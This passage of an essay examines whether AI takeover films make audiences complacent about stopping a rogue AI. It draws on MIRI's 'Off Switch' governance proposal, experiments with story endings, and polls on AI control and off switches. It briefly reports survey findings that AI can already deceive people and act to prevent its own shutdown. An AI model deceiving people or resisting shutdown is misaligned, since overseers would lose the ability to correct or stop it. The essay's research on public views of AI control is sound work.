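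In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use "Off Switch" more broadly, to mean the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide on demand. Governments would have to know where the specialised chips are, monitor how they are used and be able to enforce a halt. Barnett and Scher, who work at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, want such a halt to happen eventually and think it might have to last for decades. They argue that people who disagree should still want the ability to call one.

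They admit that this would be hard to build and would delay the benefits of AI. It would also require rival governments to trust one another's inspections, which the governments chasing the Entity's key would never have done. But people could use this switch before a dangerous system exists, while the machines can't yet resist and are still in buildings people can find.

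## What audiences learn about control from these endings

Governments are unlikely to build an off switch of that kind unless voters want one well before an emergency, and voters may be learning from films to expect a rescue later. In most films about a dangerous AI, people win, usually near the end and often after earlier attempts have failed. Someone who has watched a dozen of these films could understandably think that people can stop a dangerous AI at the last minute and try again if the first attempt fails.

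### Fear of AI and confidence in a rescue

Takeover films could persuade viewers both that an AI is more likely to turn on people and that people are more likely to stop it. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI will one day try to take over, and that people would stop nine out of ten attempts. She would therefore put the chance of a successful takeover at 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent. After years of takeover films, she thinks the chance of an attempt is 40 per cent, but that people would stop 98 out of 100. Her estimate of the chance of a successful takeover has fallen to 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.8 per cent. She is more afraid of rogue AI than she used to be, but she sees less need to do anything about it. A pollster who asked her only whether AI might turn on people would wrongly conclude that the films had made her more cautious.

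Searches found no experiment that varies whether people defeat a fictional AI. A direct test would show people the same film with different endings, in which the heroes stop the machine at the first attempt, stop it after several failures, or lose. Researchers would then ask viewers how likely a real takeover is, whether people could stop one after it had begun, and whether they would get another try if they failed. The existing evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from stories about other dangers, or from people who chose for themselves which films to watch.

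### Experiments that change the ending

Some of the closest experiments concern climate change. In a study published in 2020, 200 Americans read an illustrated text about climate change that was identical except for its ending, which was either hopeful or pessimistic. They then rated how much risk global warming posed to people's health, safety or prosperity on a scale from 0 to 7. The average rating was 5.20 after the hopeful ending and 5.66 after the pessimistic one. If the ending made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eighteen (p = 0.055), which just misses the usual standard of one in twenty.

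The researchers repeated the experiment with 449 people, using a video and changing only its last six seconds. Participants then also read the hopeful or pessimistic version of the text's closing passages. Perceived risk was 5.17 after the hopeful ending and 5.56 after the pessimistic one (p = 0.032). In both experiments the gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. This is a small effect, though the change to the video was also small. People who got the pessimistic ending also reported stronger emotions, and the researchers think this explains why they saw more risk.

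If films work the same way, a victory over the machine makes rogue AI seem slightly less dangerous than a defeat would. The comparison is loose, though, because the hopeful climate ending told people that they could still solve the problem, while *I, Robot* ends with Spooner having already solved it, which leaves the audience nothing to do.

A third experiment, with 1,115 people chosen to represent the American population, added a fatalistic ending in which it was too late to turn things around. This time the researchers measured outcome efficacy, the belief that one's own actions affect how a problem turns out, by asking people how far they agreed that their actions influenced climate change. They found no significant difference between the three endings.

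The researchers still argue that gloomier endings increase outcome efficacy, because these endings stirred up more emotion and people who felt more emotion had more faith in their own actions. This argument is weak because the researchers assigned the endings at random but couldn't assign the emotions, and people who already believed that their actions mattered may have been easier to move. Comparing the endings directly is more reliable, and it suggests that neither hope nor being told it was too late made much difference to outcome efficacy.

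Outcome efficacy may also be the wrong thing to measure for films about AI. Viewers of *The Final Reckoning* see a man climb between two biplanes to save the world, and they could easily come away confident that someone else will stop the AI.

Hamby and Brinberg (2016), in *Happily Ever After*, got a result that seems to favour happy endings. In three studies of cautionary stories, which are meant to warn the audience, a positive ending led people to reflect more on the story's meaning, and they then believed its message more strongly.

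This is compatible with the climate results because the climate researchers asked people how big a danger was, while Hamby and Brinberg measured how far people accepted a story's lesson. After reading about a driver who sends a text message, crashes and fully recovers, someone might be more convinced that texting at the wheel is wrong but a little less frightened of car crashes. The endings also seem to affect people in different ways, since the gloomy climate endings stirred their emotions while the happy endings gave them more reason to think.

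How a happy ending affects a viewer's ideas about AI would therefore depend on the lesson the viewer takes from the film. *WarGames* ends happily, and its most obvious lesson is that nobody wins a nuclear war. The happy ending could make that lesson more convincing, and it didn't stop Reagan from asking whether someone could really break into the military's computers. A viewer of *Age of Ultron* may conclude that people shouldn't build a machine like Ultron, or that brave people who stick together can beat one. By Hamby and Brinberg's account, the victory could strengthen either lesson.

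Some evidence also supports showing people a bad ending. *The effect of ending disclosure on the persuasiveness of narrative PSAs* (2021) reports four experiments with public service announcements about people whose misbehaviour ends badly. The announcements were more persuasive when they showed the bad outcome than when they left it out. People who saw the outcome thought harder about how the characters could have prevented it.

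*Colossus: The Forbin Project* has this kind of ending, and it seems to provoke this kind of thinking. The reviewer at Sci-fi Interfaces asked why nobody had given the computer a panic button. Viewers have less reason to ask what HAL's designers should have done differently, because Bowman shuts HAL down. But the experiments compared a bad ending with no ending, as in *Dead Reckoning*, which President Biden watched and which leaves the Entity at large. They didn't compare a bad ending with a happy one, so they don't contradict Hamby and Brinberg.

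### How much one story can change

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments with radio dramas, television programmes and films, involving 24,380 people. In the 63 experiments that compared people who got a story with people who got nothing or something unrelated, the story moved attitudes, beliefs and behaviour towards its message by an average of 0.236 standard deviations. Even if these results apply to films about AI, the effects are probably modest.

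If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.236 moves a person whose opinion is exactly in the middle past another 9 per cent of the audience, to the 59th percentile. The table gives the same calculation for several groups of experiments.

| Experiments | Average effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Where a person from the middle ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.236 | 0.139 to 0.332 | 59th percentile |
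| In a laboratory | 0.322 | 0.188 to 0.455 | 63rd |
| Online | 0.276 | −0.018 to 0.570 | 61st |
| In everyday settings | 0.112 | −0.080 to 0.303 | 54th |
| Stories made to educate | 0.233 | 0.128 to 0.338 | 59th |
| Stories made to entertain | 0.241 | 0.084 to 0.399 | 60th |

In experiments, stories made purely to entertain changed people about as much as stories designed to persuade them, so a film may teach its audience something even if its makers didn't intend it to. But the effect was only about a third as large in everyday settings, where most people watch films and can be distracted, as in the laboratory. The interval for everyday settings also includes zero, so there may be no effect there. The experiments in the two settings tended to use different stories and subjects, so the setting may not account for the whole difference.

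Rahmani and colleagues found that effects measured after more than a day were nearly as large as those measured immediately (0.199 against 0.268). However, nearly all the researchers who tested the same people both early and late found a decline, and their results are better evidence of how long an effect lasts. Stories also had no clear advantage over factual messages with the same content. The main strength of stories may be that people choose to watch them. Millions of people have paid to see Tom Cruise fight an AI for about three hours, and hardly anyone would choose to watch safety advice of that length.

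People watch more than one film. If each takeover film moved viewers by 0.1 standard deviations and the effects simply added up, ten films would move a person from the middle of the audience to the 84th percentile. The effects probably don't simply add up, because the tenth film mostly repeats the lessons of the first nine, and the effect of each may have faded before the next comes out. The worry about AI films is about a lifetime of similar stories, and the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues combined provide very little evidence about that.

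The appendix to *The Persuasive Effects of Narrative Entertainment* lists experiments on subjects ranging from cancer screening to ethnic prejudice, but AI doesn't appear to be among them. A few of the experiments show that it would be practical to test the endings of AI stories. Bilandzic and Sukalla (2019) showed students different edits of *Hell*, a German post-apocalyptic film, to study attitudes to the environment. Sangalang and colleagues (2019) showed smokers videos correcting misinformation, with happy, sad, angry or frightening endings.

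The missing test would need a fairly large audience. Researchers would need about 280 people per ending to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.236 standard deviations between two endings, and about 1,250 per ending if the real difference were 0.112. Changing the last few minutes of a film may well have less effect than showing the film at all, so even 1,250 per ending could be too few.

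### What science fiction viewers think about AI

Researchers have directly studied whether science fiction affects opinions about AI, though not whether its endings do. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, looked at whether it turns Americans against autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. They describe the results on the politics site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of hits that included several with killer robots. Half the sample answered this before giving their views on the weapons, so they had the films in mind, and the other half answered it afterwards.

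Young and Carpenter found that reminding people of the films made no significant difference overall, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". But people who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more than others did, and the gap was wider among those who answered the film questions first. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their view in their own words. Young and Carpenter conclude that most opposition comes from fears about the weapons themselves.

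Heavy viewers may distrust armed machines because of the films, or they may enjoy the films because they already distrust such machines. If the films are responsible, their keenest viewers have learned nearly the opposite of the lesson people worry about, because someone who opposes a weapon while engineers are still developing it isn't counting on a hero to disable it later.

*Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reports that among 287 people, those who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes to robots, whether the films showed robots in a good or a bad light. The films may have made viewers fonder of robots, but people who already like robots presumably also watch more films about them. The finding doesn't contradict Young and Carpenter, because people can like robots and still not want them armed.

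*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020. On a list of things that AI might be able to do, 19 per cent (228 people) ticked "take over the world" and about half ticked "replace human jobs". People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could take over the world.

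Whether people found AI on the screen realistic did seem to matter. Of those who did, 24 per cent thought AI could take over the world, compared with 19 per cent of those who found it unrealistic. Nader and colleagues report a significant relationship, but the gap between these two groups alone could easily be due to chance. The difference in optimism was much larger. Among people with a firm view, 83 per cent of those who found screen AI realistic were optimistic about AI's future, compared with 64 per cent of those who didn't.

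This is roughly the pattern to expect if films teach that machines may rebel and that everything will turn out well. There is also a more mundane explanation. More people in the survey associated AI on the screen with helpful robots than with killer ones, so those who found it realistic may have been thinking of WALL-E. Nader and colleagues also asked how realistic the AI in particular films was. For *I, Robot*, 51 per cent called it realistic, against 44 per cent for *2001* and 35 per cent for the *Terminator* films. They did not ask how realistic the AI's defeat was, so we don't know how many of that 51 per cent also found the nanites in *I, Robot* believable.

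A vivid story can raise concern about AI. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics. All the stories raised readers' concern, and those about a victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The experiment didn't vary how the stories ended. But if vividness explains the effect, a film's rescue may stay with viewers as firmly as its threat, because film-makers usually spend a good part of the budget on making the rescue vivid too.

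### A war that people survive

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) offers more direct evidence of what people picture. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, none of whom was studying science or technology. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the students really expected.

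Fifty of the 60 students interviewed brought up science fiction without being asked. Most easily described a bad future, often just by naming *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Their good futures were vaguer, with better hospitals and robots to wash the dishes. Even students who avoided the genre had picked up its plots from jokes and conversation. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Seven of the eight who thought science fiction hadn't influenced them still mentioned it.

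One student described everything in flames and a civil war between humans and robots, with the survivors perhaps living in smaller civilisations under a robot dictatorship, and added, "That's the worst I can imagine." Its survivors might get a second try, whereas Yudkowsky imagines a worse outcome in which nobody is left to fight. The student's scenario is a single answer from interviews that weren't about how to stop a rogue AI, but it comes straight from the part of the *Terminator* story that Yudkowsky's argument rules out.

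Most students didn't expect the films to come true. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic and only six thought it entirely unrealistic, while the rest generally found some truth in it, much exaggerated. Several pointed out that a film needs conflict to attract an audience. People who discount the robots for this reason may also discount the rescue, since they know an action hero is likely to win. Vicsek and Pinter don't report anyone saying this about the rescue, however, and a viewer can easily doubt that robots will turn dangerous without considering whether they could be switched off.

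Many students put the very bad futures 100 to 200 years away. This kind of complacency doesn't depend on how the stories end. A student who expects trouble in 2200 has little reason to care what safeguards a company builds this year, even if she thinks the machines would win. Vicsek and Pinter also warn that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they sound like the plot of a film. A few students had reacted against the films' gloom by becoming more positive about AI.

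The films influenced students somewhat less in the second round of interviews. In 2021–22, many students had no experience of AI beyond simple voice assistants, so they relied on films. By 2024–25, many had used ChatGPT or similar programs, and they talked more about misinformation and jobs. Some thought these programs made the films look exaggerated, while others thought the films now seemed more plausible. Sixty students in one city can't represent the public, but they show how someone can know the films well, doubt them and still be unable to picture a disaster any other way.

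### What polls say about control

National polls make it hard to argue simply that films have made people complacent about AI. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo, 63 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control, and 53 per cent that it would destroy humanity, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*. YouGov's *How much responsibility do we have to treat human-like AI well* reports that 42 per cent of Britons expect a superintelligence to treat people badly, while 15 per cent expect it to treat them well. YouGov speculates that decades of *Terminator* and *Matrix* films may partly explain this.

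People's beliefs about losing control don't always fit together. In the American poll, 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced to control, and 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 24 per cent must have given both answers. This combination is odd but not strictly contradictory, since people can lose control of something less intelligent than they are. At least one person in ten must also have thought it likely that AI would escape control but not that it would destroy humanity. Some of them may expect a harmless machine or a tolerable dictatorship, and others may expect somebody to stop the AI in time, but the poll didn't distinguish between them.

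The films are unlikely to have caused most of this worry by themselves. In the 2020 survey by Nader and colleagues, 49 per cent were optimistic about the future of AI and 20 per cent were pessimistic. In June 2026, an AI Policy Institute poll of Americans found 56 per cent more concerned than excited and 18 per cent more excited than concerned. The questions and samples differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. But people had been watching HAL and Skynet for decades before 2020, and the biggest change between the two surveys was in AI itself.

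People can worry about AI without knowing how control might fail. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, the pollster Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults when AI would have each of several abilities, if it didn't already. Just under half knew that AI can already deceive people, and even fewer knew that it can already act to prevent its own shutdown. Some of those who didn't know about shutdown may expect AI to gain that ability in a few years, but the rest may still think a machine has to accept being switched off.

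Those who knew more about what AI can do were more worried. Of the people who scored highest on the list, 77 per cent thought that the risk of AI becoming uncontrollable was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52 per cent of the lowest scorers. This counts against the view that fear of AI comes mainly from ignorance and watching too many films. It doesn't prove that knowledge causes the worry, since worried people may read more about the subject.

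The most direct evidence about off switches is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. In it, 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6 per cent disagreed. Democrats and Republicans differed by five points. By coincidence, the government order that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models came the day after the poll ended.

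The pollsters didn't say what the switch would be. The AI Policy Institute explains that it could mean controls on specialised chips, a way to withdraw access to a model, or cutting the power to a data centre. People who agreed may have understood that no such guarantee exists and wanted somebody to create one. They may equally have pictured Bowman disconnecting HAL. The poll asked whether there should be a switch, so we can't tell from the answers whether people thought it would work against a machine that had prepared for it.

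In the same poll, 82 per cent of voters agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, so at least 68 per cent agreed with both statements. People who relied on a last-minute rescue would have little reason to make companies wait, so this result is stronger evidence against the worry about films than the fear reported in the other polls.

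The poll result would count for more if the answers depended less on the question. The pollsters also asked voters to choose between mandatory safety standards, which would require companies to prevent AI from evading human control, and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Only 21 per cent chose the ban, while 66 per cent preferred the standards. Yet the ban is close to what 82 per cent had just agreed to, though it would also apply to less capable systems. Many voters seem to want companies to wait until control is certain, unless the alternative is a promise of good safeguards.

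A pollster could learn more by also asking whether people could shut down a powerful AI after it had begun to resist them, and whether they would get another chance if the first attempt failed. Asking how many takeover films each person had seen would show whether people who watch more of them are more confident. Researchers would still need to randomly assign people to watch versions of a film with different endings to find out whether the films caused that confidence.
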